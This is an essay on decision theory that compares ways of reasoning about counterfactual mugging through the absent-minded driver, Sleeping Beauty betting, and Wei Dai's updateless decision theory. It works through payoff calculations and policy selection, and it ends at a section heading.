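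Kment himself doesn't think that dominance always settles what to choose, because of a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It must either raise its arm or keep it down, and its choice also places a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws, made it inevitable that the agent would keep its arm down. Raising its arm wins the agent $10 if the proposition is true and loses it $1 if the proposition is false. Keeping its arm down wins it $1 if the proposition is true and loses it $10 if the proposition is false.

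The agent has no causal influence over the past or the laws, and raising its arm is better by $9 whether the proposition is true or false. But given determinism, everyone who raises an arm loses $1 and everyone who doesn't wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that the agent should keep its arm down. The argument for raising it relies on the chance of winning $10, which the agent could win only by doing something the past had made impossible.

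Kment's remedy is to hold fixed the facts that the agent's decision does not causally affect, while evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. An agent should then calculate like an evidential decision theorist if it is certain that facts beyond its influence determine its choice, and like a causal decision theorist if it is certain that they don't. An agent that is unsure should take a weighted average of the two results. The dominance argument for refusing is therefore much weaker for an agent that knows it is a deterministic program than for one that thinks its choice is still open.

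However, Ahmed's bet is more extreme than the coin flip. It is logically impossible to raise one's arm and win the $10, whereas some algorithms do refuse on heads and pay on tails. A causal theorist could concede Ahmed's point about the bet and still think dominance settles the coin flip for an agent that isn't sure its own algorithm ignores the coin.

### Leong's Principle F and independence

Leong also held the other choice fixed while examining a rule he had proposed to explain refusal in counterfactual mugging: whatever an agent knows before it decides must be true in every alternative it considers. He was not defending causal decision theory, and in his 2019 post he was willing to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

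He called this rule Principle F. For an agent that has seen heads, it holds only the coin's result fixed. The agent has not observed what it would have done on tails, so the principle doesn't determine whether *t* should change when *h* does. Leong admitted that to reach his conclusion he also had to assume the two choices were independent.

Principle F can also be used against him. If the agent knows before deciding that it would make the same choice on both sides of the coin, Principle F holds *h* = *t* fixed, and the agent pays. To keep the alternatives in which the choices differ, Leong had to treat this knowledge differently from knowledge of the coin. He proposed erasing what the agent knows about how it decides, arguing that an agent that knew it always maximized its payoff would otherwise have only one alternative left.

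Erasing the agent's self-knowledge makes all four rows available, including "refuse on heads, pay on tails". But the agent still has to decide which row to compare with paying on both sides. Refusing on heads alone yields $100 more, while refusing on both sides yields $9,900 less. If the agent assumes the two decisions are independent, it compares paying on both sides with refusing on heads alone.

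An agent that evaluates single acts this way ends up with nothing. A causal decision theorist can accept this as the best the agent could do, given predictions it couldn't affect. Leong instead blamed the practice of evaluating single acts. He doubted that an exception for cases like the prisoner's dilemma could save it. Such an exception seemed to him an unprincipled fudge, though he admitted he had no solid argument against it.

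Leong's 2026 restatement, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, has a similar aim. Its subtitle describes it as an attempt to explode "decision-theoretic consequentialism", by which he means no longer caring about possible worlds in which an observation went differently.

The causal theorist and Leong use the same calculation to argue for opposite conclusions. The critic can avoid both conclusions by rejecting independence, since an agent that varies its choices together gets the $9,900 while still evaluating single acts. Leong's argument against evaluating single acts therefore works only if there is a good reason to erase the agent's self-knowledge. In the original exchange, he called erasing it only his tendency and said he was still somewhat confused. After conceding the critic's point, he suggested raising the payment on tails to $200 to get around it.

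### The absent-minded driver

Economists have debated a similar question about cases in which nobody doubts that the two choices match. The best-known example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. Taking the second highway exit gets him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another, so he can't plan to act differently at each.

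If the driver has to do the same thing at every exit, the best plan is to continue, which gets him to the motel. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the second. Leaving then seems to be worth half of 4, or 2, which is more than the motel is worth. He is tempted to change his plan even though he always knew he would reach an exit. But if he is the sort of driver who leaves at exits, he would have left at the first one. So this must be the first exit, and he should continue.

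The numbers are more revealing if the driver can leave the decision to chance, for example by spinning a wheel at each exit. Let *p* be his probability of continuing. The plan he makes in the bar has an expected payoff of:

*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

Suppose the driver follows this plan and reaches an exit. Over many trips he would reach the first exit every time and the second exit on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of the exits he reaches would be first exits. He therefore assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first exit.

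He could begin by varying only his present choice, assuming that he would still continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4, or 8/5. If this is the first exit, continuing gives him a one-third chance of getting home and a two-thirds chance of reaching the motel, for an expected value of 2. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

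Alternatively, he could assume that whatever probability he picks now will apply at both exits. If he keeps his belief at 3/5, the expected payoff is:

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

By this calculation, the driver's expected payoff is highest when *p*, his probability of continuing at each exit, is 1/3, and switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises it from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at each exit averages only 1 per trip, compared with 4/3 under the original plan of 2/3.

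One problem is that the driver's belief no longer fits his behavior. If he continues only one time in three, three-quarters of the exits he sees are first exits. With that belief, the same calculation gives a 1/2 probability of continuing. Adjusting the belief again gives 5/12, and the sequence converges to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein identify this as the only rule the driver would not want to change under this way of reasoning, but it is still worse than his original plan.

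He could also let his belief change along with his choice from the start. The formula then becomes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. A commenter on a forum post by Wei Dai, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, explained why this still falls short of the best plan. A trip past both exits involves two instances of the decision but only one payoff, and the formula counts that payoff twice, once at each exit.

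| What the driver varies at an exit | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| This exit only, with belief 3/5 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Both exits, with belief 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Both exits, revising until belief and choice fit | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Both exits and the belief together | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The first method succeeds because it counts the effect at each exit once. A small increase in the probability of continuing at the first exit alone raises the payoff by 4 − 3*p* per unit of increase. The same increase at the second exit lowers the payoff by 3 per unit whenever the driver gets that far, which happens on a fraction *p* of trips. The total effect on the plan is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero when *p* is 2/3. A driver who varies one exit at a time arrives at the same sum because he weighs the first exit against the second in the ratio 1 to *p*. A driver who varies both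 exits together counts the effect at the second exit twice, once when he imagines being at the first exit and again when he imagines being at the second.

The driver can also correct the double counting by changing his beliefs. He can count trips instead of exits, dividing the probability of each trip equally among the exits he sees on it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying to commentators in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, report Grove and Halpern's result that, with these beliefs, a strategy has the same expected payoff at an exit as it had in the bar. A driver who varies both exits together therefore gets the right answer, which is to continue with probability 2/3. But a driver who varies one exit at a time no longer does. He now gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit, so leaving seems to be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, and he abandons his plan and always continues.

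In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argued that there was never a paradox. In their view, the driver at one exit controls only what he does there, and he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit. Their companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, repeats that the best decision at the planning stage is also the best when the time comes to act.

Piccione and Rubinstein found these assumptions plausible but not compulsory. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing his mind now was no evidence about what he would do later in identical circumstances. Defenders of the link make the same complaint about the coin flip. Milano and Perea (2023) share it in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, arguing that the driver at the second exit is the same person with the same powers of reasoning, so if he would choose differently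 at one exit, he would probably do so at the other.

Milano and Perea defend the answer of 0.53. They think the driver does learn something when he sees an exit, namely that he hasn't already turned off toward the dangerous area. They also prove that he can avoid a Dutch strategy only if his beliefs about where he will end up follow their updating rule. A Dutch strategy is a set of bets that he would accept one by one but that together lose money however the trip turns out.

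This is a good argument for Milano and Perea's probabilities, but a weaker one for their driving advice. In the proof, the driver evaluates each bet without assuming that he would take the same bet at the other exit, because he has no immediate control over what he does there. But when he chooses how to drive, he assumes that his choices at both exits change together. So the betting argument supports beliefs that suit an agent who varies one choice at a time, while Milano and Perea give those beliefs to a driver who varies both. That driver earns slightly less per trip than one who sticks to the original plan.

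### Sleeping Beauty's tickets

The Sleeping Beauty problem helps show how links between choices interact with probabilities. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes the standard version. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell one waking from another.

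Halfers think that when Beauty wakes, she should assign a probability of 1/2 to heads, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing new. Thirders think she should assign 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. If the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, the coin would land heads in about half of the experiments, but only about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

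Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket for *x* dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys at every waking, she loses *x* on heads and gains 2(1 − *x*) on tails, because she buys two tickets. On Sunday, the expected value of this plan is 1 − 1.5*x*, so she should be willing to pay up to two-thirds of a dollar per ticket.

How much she will pay for a ticket when she wakes depends on whether she is a halfer or a thirder, and on whether she links her purchases. If she links them, then when she considers buying a ticket she also imagines buying one at the other waking.

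| How Beauty decides | Value of buying at price *x* | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| By a plan made on Sunday | 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) | 2/3 |
| As a thirder, unlinked | 1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × (1 − *x*) | 2/3 |
| As a halfer, linked | 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) | 2/3 |
| As a thirder, linked | 1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) | 4/5 |
| As a halfer, unlinked | 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) | 1/2 |

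The linked thirder pays too much because she counts the second waking twice, once in her probabilities and once in her purchases. If tickets cost 75 cents, she buys them, loses 75 cents on heads and gains 50 cents on tails, for an average loss of 12.5 cents per experiment. The unlinked halfer doesn't count the second waking at all, so she turns down tickets at 60 cents, although buying them would earn her an average of 10 cents per experiment.

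Other bets can hurt the unlinked halfer more. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agreement, in a problem with the same structure, that would earn Beauty $1.10 on heads and cost her $1 on tails. If the experimenters offer it at every waking, she accepts each time and gains $1.10 on heads or loses $2 on tails. Suppose that on Sunday they also offer her a bet that costs her $1.40 on heads and earns her $1.50 on tails. This bet also looks favorable at even odds, but if she takes all the bets, she loses 30 cents on heads and 50 cents on tails.

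We can't work out Beauty's beliefs from her purchases, since a thirder who treats her decisions as unlinked will pay the same as a halfer who treats them as linked. Armstrong notes more generally that causal decision theorists who are thirders usually make the same decisions as evidential decision theorists who are halfers. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) treats these two pairings as separate standards for a stable choice, alongside the plan that is best at the outset.

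So an agent that is unsure where it is in a problem has to choose its probabilities together with whether to treat its choices as linked. It can't infer that it should vary its choices together just because they always match. Sleeping Beauty's purchases are certain to match, but a thirder who holds the other purchase fixed still gets the price right.

The second successful pairing is also restricted, in that the agent assumes a change in its choice carries over only to situations it cannot tell apart from the present one. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example of what can happen when the link extends further. A coin is equally likely to land heads, tails or on its edge. If it lands heads, Beauty wakes once, in one recognizable situation, and if it lands tails, she wakes once, in another. If it lands on its edge, she wakes twice, once in each situation.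 Each time she wakes, she must choose Left or Right. Left pays $3 per waking on heads or tails and nothing on edge, while Right pays $2 per waking on edge and nothing otherwise.

The best plan is always to choose Left, which is worth 2/3 × $3, or $2. Always choosing Right is worth only 1/3 × $4, or about $1.33. But suppose Beauty is a halfer and wakes in the first situation. Waking there rules out tails, so she gives heads and edge a probability of 1/2 each. If she assumes she would choose the same way in the second situation, Left is worth $1.50 and Right is worth $2, so she chooses Right. By symmetry, she would choose Right in the second situation too.

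This example is closer to the coin-flip problem than the driver and ticket-sale examples are, because Beauty can tell her two situations apart but still links her choices. If she had held her other choice fixed, she would have valued Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, not counting any money from the other choice, and would have chosen correctly.

### Where the coin flip differs

The critic has a good reply to the charge of double counting. In the driver and ticket cases, the agent has the same information each time it chooses and doesn't know where it is. Halfers and thirders disagree about how to handle this uncertainty. In the coin-flip problem, the agent has seen heads, so it gives heads a probability of 1 and has no probability left to divide between locations.

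In the three-sided coin example, the problem comes from the edge result, where Beauty makes two choices and collects the payoffs from both. The two branches of an ordinary coin flip never both happen, so the agent never adds their payoffs together. When a linked agent on heads calculates that paying is $9,900 better than refusing, it is comparing the payoffs it would receive if its choices match.

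The driver example doesn't give the defender of independence much support either. At both exits, the driver wants the same trip to end well. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that when a single agent has one payoff to maximize, changing one choice at a time never improves on its best plan. In the coin-flip problem, the agent judges its choice on heads by the payoff on heads and its choice on tails by the payoff on tails. Changing one choice does improve on paying on both sides, since the agent in each branch could gain $100 by refusing. So even though holding the other choice fixed works for the driver, that is no evidence that it works here.

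Even when the payoff is shared, a plan can pass the test without being the best one, if improving on it would require two changes at once. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that a causal thirder's stable choices are exactly the points that meet the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. These are standard conditions for a maximum, but points other than the true maximum can also meet them. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) adds that the causal calculation is only a first-order approximation to the effect of changing the whole strategy, and can give unreasonable values for large changes.

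Varying choices separately can also make an agent consider combinations that it could never produce. Itzhak Gilboa, one of the economists who replied to the original driver paper, modeled the driver as two agents, either of whom might reach the first exit. In one solution to this game, one agent always leaves and the other always continues, which yields 2 on average, more than the 4/3 from the driver's best plan. But the real driver can't follow this solution because he can't tell the exits apart. Similarly, an agent whose decision ignores the coin can't refuse on heads and pay on tails, although other agents could.

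One version of the coin-flip problem brings back the driver's uncertainty. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent seeing the opposite coin result. An agent that sees heads could then be the real one, or a simulation run after the real coin has landed tails. If these are equally likely and the agent wants the real one to do well, paying has a 50% chance of costing the real agent $100 and a 50% chance of earning it $10,000. The agent should therefore pay even if it holds *t* fixed. Halfers and thirders agree about the probabilities here, because exactly one agent sees heads however the real coin lands.

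An agent can reach this result just by judging its choice by its expected value before the flip, without suspecting that it is a simulation. By that measure, paying on heads is worth $4,950 even with *t* held fixed. An agent that holds the other choice fixed will refuse only if it also ignores what its present choice would bring in the other branch.

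## The case for choosing one plan for both branches

An agent can make its two choices together instead of working out how they are related. It picks a policy covering heads and tails, then follows the policy for whichever side it sees. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 and later changed it so that agents choose this way, after finding a problem that an agent can't solve by assuming either that its choices match or that they differ.

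### The numbered copies

Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

It is easy to see what would work. Copy 1 could take A and copy 2 could take B, for example. Dai wanted to know whether an agent could get there just by considering what its own choice implies about the other copy's. The original version of his theory, which he now calls UDT1, made decisions in this way. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. On receiving an input *X*, a UDT1 agent scores each possible output *Y* by:

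EUₓ(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The sum runs over every possible course of events *E*. *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values *E*, and *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that *E* would happen if the algorithm returned *Y* on input *X*. The agent returns the output with the highest score. *M* is known as the agent's mathematical intuition, and Dai does not say exactly how it works.

For copy 1, the score of each option depends on what *M* implies about copy 2. Dai considers two possibilities:

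- Suppose that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, if copy 1 chooses B, copy 2 also chooses B. Both options then score $0. This can't be right, since the copies could have had $10 each.
- Suppose that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B. By symmetry, if copy 1 chooses B, copy 2 chooses A. Both options then score $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and might as well choose A too, in which case they both get nothing.

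A weaker link doesn't help. If the copies' choices match with probability *m* whichever option copy 1 takes, both options score 10(1 − *m*), so copy 1 is indifferent for every value of *m*. If both copies break the tie in favor of A, they lose. A tie-breaking rule that used the copy's number, such as "A if my number is odd", would work, but it would solve the problem without the link. The copies could also choose at random, which would earn them $5 each on average.

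One participant in the forum discussion showed that a UDT1 agent can succeed if its expectations are certain and correct, including about what would happen if someone altered one copy's output and left the other's alone. This last requirement amounts to treating the copies' choices as independent, which works better here than either of the links Dai considered. Only two sets of expectations meet these requirements: copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, or the reverse. The agent still needs a way to settle on one of them. Another participant objected that an agent's expectations should come from its general way of reasoning about the world, and that choosing them to suit one game was cheating.

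### Dai's repair

In Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, the agent scores whole policies. McAllister writes a policy as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and its score as:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

Here *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that *E* would happen if the algorithm implemented *f*. The agent finds the highest-scoring policy, *f*\*, and only then looks at its input *X* and returns *f*\*(*X*). In the numbered-copies problem, it has four policies to compare.

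| Choice on input 1 | Choice on input 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows are still tied, but this is now harmless. Both copies do the same calculation without using their numbers, so any fixed tie-breaking rule leads them to the same row. They then look at their numbers and choose different options. Under UDT1, copies that broke a tie in the same way took the same option.

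Dai considered the repair straightforward when all the agents have the same source code and preferences, but he was much less hopeful about other cases. In a harder version, the two agents are identical except that each cares about its own payoff. If they choose differently, one gets 4 and the other gets 5, and who gets more depends on which agent makes which choice. If they choose alike, both get nothing. No policy is best for both agents because they rank the outcomes differently. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues more broadly that updateless decision theory provides no conceptual tools for coordination between several agents.

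### The button game

Cousin_it, who had independently come up with the symmetric coin-flip problem, offered another game to show why the repair matters. Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500; if only one obeys, each wins $100; if neither obeys, they win nothing. Cousin_it claimed that an agent following UDT1 can't solve this game, although it has only one equilibrium.

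Another forum writer was puzzled by this, because obeying seems better unless the agent thinks that its obedience makes the other player less likely to obey. In fact, even that wouldn't make disobeying better. Let *p* be the probability that Bob obeys if Alice obeys, and *q* the probability that he obeys if she doesn't. Then:

Value of obeying = 500*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 + 400*p*

Value of disobeying = 100*q*

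Obeying is worth at least $100 and disobeying is worth at most $100. They are equal only if Bob is certain to do the opposite of what Alice does.

Cousin_it replied that he had in mind an agent that acts on proofs instead of probabilities. Such an agent in Alice's position, told to press button 1, looks for a proof that the payoff will be $500 if everyone who receives this instruction obeys it. If Bob is told to press button 2, the premise doesn't cover him, so there is no easy way to prove the conclusion. An agent that considers whole policies can start from the premise that everyone does as instructed, which implies the $500 payoff.

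The button game therefore supports the repair only for agents that need proofs. The numbered copies problem is better evidence, because a UDT1 agent can fail it even if it reasons with probabilities.

### Joint choice and the value before the flip

The coin-flip problem looks like the numbered-copies problem because in each, the same algorithm receives one of two inputs, and the payoff depends on its output for both. "Choosing a policy" can mean settling both choices together, or judging them by their value before the flip. UDT1.1 includes both ideas, but they solve different problems. Saying that an agent should choose a policy is therefore not enough to show that it should pay after the coin flip.

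Choosing a single policy for both sides of the coin is not enough in the coin-flip problem. An agent that ranks the four policies by their payoff on the side it has seen refuses on both sides and gets $0.

The value before the flip, 4,950*h* + 4,950*t*, has no term that contains both *h* and *t*. Paying on either outcome adds $4,950 whether or not the agent would pay on the other. An agent that judges by this value can therefore make the two choices independently and still arrive at the best policy.

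| How an agent on heads compares its options | Judged by payoff on heads | Judged by value before the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Varies *h* and holds *t* fixed | Refuses, to save $100 | Pays, to gain $4,950 |
| Varies *h* and *t* together | Pays, to gain $9,900 | Pays, to gain $9,900 |
| Ranks all four policies | Refuses, expecting $10,000 | Pays, expecting $9,900 |

The numbered copies need the other idea, which is to settle both choices together. Let *a* be 1 if copy 1 chooses A and 0 if it chooses B, and let *b* record copy 2's choice in the same way. Each copy's payoff is then 10(*a* + *b* − 2*ab*). Because of the last term, the best value of *a* depends on *b*. Both copies already want the same thing, so changing the standpoint from which they judge their choices doesn't help.

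A different coin-flip game would require both ideas. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would pay on exactly one side. An agent that knows it would treat both sides alike can only choose between losing $100 and getting nothing, so it refuses. An agent that ranks policies by their payoff on the side it has seen also refuses on both sides, because on each side it prefers the policy of paying only on the other. An agent that ranks policies by their expected value before the flip, and breaks ties consistently, pays on only one side and averages $9,950.

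*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a standard argument for choosing policies. It compares agents that select policies with agents that work out the best action given what they have observed. Soares and Fallenstein say that policy selectors do better whenever the two methods disagree, because a policy selector can always imitate an agent that conditions on its observations, but not the other way round. They trace the idea to David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for making decisions by choosing a global policy.

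In the main example, a researcher who can predict what a wealthy artificial agent will do tries to blackmail it. The researcher has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, during which the agent can stop it by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher will deploy the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. A causal decision theorist who finds the virus already deployed pays to avoid the larger loss, so the researcher deploys it against such an agent but not against one whose policy is to refuse.

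But the agent makes only one choice in this example, whether to pay after the virus appears, so it has nothing to coordinate. If it ranked the policies "pay" and "refuse" on the assumption that the virus was already there, it would choose to pay. As in the original coin flip, the policy selector does better because it ranks the policies from a different standpoint, one that doesn't assume the virus is already there.

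### The dependence that remains

An agent that judges by value before the flip doesn't need a link between *h* and *t*, but it does need its choice on heads to make a difference to what the predictor would forecast about heads. The predictor would use that forecast on tails, to decide whether to hand over the $10,000. Call the two forecasts *h′* and *t′*, with 1 for payment and 0 for refusal. The value before the flip is then:

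−50*h* − 50*t* + 5,000*h′* + 5,000*t′*

If *h′* always equals *h* and *t′* always equals *t*, this reduces to 4,950(*h* + *t*). If the agent instead holds both forecasts fixed while it varies its choices, every payment costs it an expected $50, and the best policy is never to pay. So someone who favors planning still has to reject the strictest form of causal reasoning about predictions. But the dependence this person needs is easier to defend than the critic's link, because it connects a choice with a forecast of that same choice, on the same input.

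When the agent makes its plan before the predictor examines it, a causal theorist can accept this dependence too, since the plan is then one of the causes of the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein rule this out in a variant of the blackmail story called Retro Blackmail, where the agent can rewrite itself only after the researcher has copied its original source code. A causal reasoner sees no connection between rewriting itself now and what the researcher will conclude from the old code. It therefore declines to become an agent that refuses blackmail, and might even pay up to $49 million to prevent the change. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that policy selection must be combined with an account of how an algorithm's output affects everything that depends on it. An agent that first considers the coin flip after seeing heads is in a similar position, because the predictor's evidence may be older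 than the agent's plan.

In the simulated version of the coin flip, an agent can get the benefits of a plan without planning, by changing its beliefs about where it is. It thinks it may be the simulation on which the predictor relies, so it pays even with *t* held fixed. But this method doesn't work in every problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, there is a simple problem in which no faithful theory of self-locating belief leads a causal decision theorist to the one policy that is best beforehand. Another result is that, for any theory in a wider class, there are problems in which causal decision theory accepts every policy that gives each option some chance, even though some of these policies are better beforehand than others.

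### Inputs and background knowledge

An agent must know its possible inputs before it can rank policies. Dai counts the agent's whole memory as input, along with its current perceptions. We can picture a UDT1.1 agent as setting its input aside unread, choosing a policy, and only then reading the input.

A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that Dai's own story is different, because the copy hears its number before it hears about the game. He suggested counting only information the agent hasn't yet processed as input, and treating everything else as part of its decision procedure, where it may affect the agent's probabilities and preferences. He worried that otherwise the agent would have to pretend not to know something that had already changed what it wanted.

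His suggestion makes a large difference in the coin-flip problem. If "heads" is already part of an agent's background knowledge, the agent ranks policies by their payoff on heads and refuses to pay. If it counts "heads" as an input, it ranks policies before using that fact and pays. The payoffs and the predictor are the same in both cases, so an agent could pay or refuse depending on whether it heard about the coin before or after it started thinking about policies.

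Dai's broader definition removes this arbitrary dependence on timing, but it also makes the agent's knowledge of the game an input. The agent then has to choose a policy for every situation it might encounter, and it needs a probability for each one. Most of these situations involve no predictor.

Schwarz objects that functional decision theory, which also sets observations aside in this way, can make plain facts irrelevant to a decision. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you can see a million dollars in the right-hand box. Under the theory, you still consider what would have been in the box if the theory recommended taking both, and on that supposition the million would probably not be there. An agent in the coin flip doesn't have to ignore anything as obvious, since it can't see what is in the envelope. It still believes that the coin landed heads, and uses that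 belief to look up what its policy prescribes. But it doesn't use the belief to choose the policy, which a defender of value after the flip finds unreasonable.

### Which probabilities to plan with

For a fair coin, the prior (the probabilities that the agent held before making its observations) seems easy to identify. Let *p* be the prior probability of heads. The value before the flip is then:

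[10,000(1 − *p*) − 100*p*] × *h* + [10,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*)] × *t*

The agent should pay on heads if the first bracket is positive, which it is for any *p* below about 0.990. Because the stakes are so unequal, the agent can be quite wrong about the coin and still choose the same policy. When *p* is 1, the first bracket becomes −100 and the agent refuses. An agent that has updated on seeing heads is in effect planning with a prior of *p* = 1.

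The problem is harder if the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose "heads" means that some distant digit of pi is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might give each result a probability of 1/2 and therefore plan to pay on both sides. After calculating the digit, it would be certain of the result and would refuse. The digit was never physically undecided, so the agent can't simply go back to the moment before a toss and must instead decide how much of its mathematical knowledge to set aside.

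In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the forum writer abramdemski (2017) suggested a method for problems like this. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs for longer. The agent then uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy for how to use what it learns from running the inductor for longer. In the pi example, the agent could first choose the policy "pay, whatever the digit turns out to be" and then calculate the digit.

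The agent still has to decide how long to run the inductor. Its beliefs are too chaotic to plan with if it stops too early, and it may already know the fact it should have planned without if it stops too late. abramdemski asked whether there is a principled way to avoid both problems. The method handles several problems that seem to call for updateless reasoning, but *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* expresses little hope that it will provide the insights one would want from a real solution.

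### Following a plan nobody made

Updateless decision theorists often appeal to dynamic consistency. When the time comes to act, a dynamically consistent agent still wants to do what it earlier judged best. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* compares dynamic inconsistency to a familiar human failing. Someone might think $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two weeks, yet strongly prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year passes, the preference for waiting fades, although the two payments are still a week apart.

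The agent in the coin-flip problem changes its mind for a different reason. In an ordinary gamble, what an agent does on heads affects only its payoff on heads. Its expected value before the flip is half of a term in *h* plus half of a term in *t*, so the best *h* is the same before and after the flip, and updating causes no conflict. In the coin-flip problem, *h* also affects the payoff on tails, because the predictor acts there on a forecast of *h*. When the agent sees heads and drops the tails payoff from its calculation, it also drops the whole benefit of paying on heads. It now wants to refuse, although its preferences over money have not changed.

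It is less clear whether that is irrational. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes two properties we might want a plan to have. A plan is choosable if an agent could rationally select it from a set of complete plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each step. Schwarz gives an example of a plan that is choosable but not implementable under one attractive form of causal decision theory.

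The example begins with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent can take one box, take both or toss a coin to decide. The predictor can foresee the agent's choice but not the result of a toss. Before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must also bet on whether the predictor correctly foresaw how many boxes it took. Betting that she did wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she didn't wins $75 or loses $25. The plans that matter most are these:

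| Plan | Payoff if she predicted one box | Payoff if she predicted two |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet on an accurate prediction | $125 | −$75 |
| Take both boxes, bet on an inaccurate prediction | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss a coin, bet on an inaccurate prediction | $125 on average | $25 on average |

A causal theorist choosing between plans can't settle on the first plan, because anyone who intends to follow it expects the $100 to be there and would rather have the second plan's $175. They can't settle on the second either, because they would then expect to lose $25. The remaining option is the coin toss, worth $75 on average. But a causal theorist who takes one decision at a time can settle on taking one box, since the other is empty, then bet on an accurate prediction and end up with $125.

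Choosing a whole plan therefore does not always help. The planner in this example does worse because they hold the prediction fixed while comparing plans. If they let the prediction vary with the plan, as an updateless agent would, the best plan would be to take one box and bet that the prediction is accurate.

The same is true of a case in *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, another of Schwarz's posts. One door leads to a box containing $7. The other leads to a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever of these you would take if you chose that door, but you don't know which one that is. The plan to go in and take the black box is worth $5 by the causal calculation, as is the plan to go in and take the white box, so the best plan is to take the $7. But if you went through the second door and took whichever box you reached for, you would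 almost certainly get $10.

Schwarz limits his discussion to problems in which the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between one choice and the next. The result of a coin flip is relevant information, so his principles don't directly settle what an agent on heads should do. His distinction is still useful. If an agent is choosing between plans, paying on both sides is the one to choose because of its value before the flip, but showing that an agent on heads could rationally carry it out requires a further argument.

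Soares and Fallenstein argue that if we were building an agent that might face blackmail, we would build one that refuses, and so would a causal decision theorist. Likewise, anyone building an agent for the coin flip would have it pay on both sides. The usual reply is that a good reason to build an agent a certain way is not automatically a good reason for the agent to act that way once it is in the situation. The agent on heads may wish it had been built to pay and still see nothing to gain now, with *t* fixed, by handing over $100.

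An agent that sees heads may also object that it never made the plan, because it first heard of the game after the coin landed. An updateless theorist can answer this fairly easily. McAllister points out that the UDT1.1 agent's calculation of the best policy doesn't depend on any input, so an agent that starts thinking on heads reaches the same policy it would have reached before the flip. It doesn't need to remember a promise or feel bound by one, but it does need a reason to rank policies with a probability of 1/2 for tails when it knows the coin landed heads.

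## What an agent can know about its own algorithm before it decides

The critic's argument for linking the two choices relies on the agent knowing that it would choose the same way on heads and on tails. An agent that knows only this still has a decision to make. If it also knows which way it will choose, the decision can become very hard to reason about.

### Knowing that the choices match

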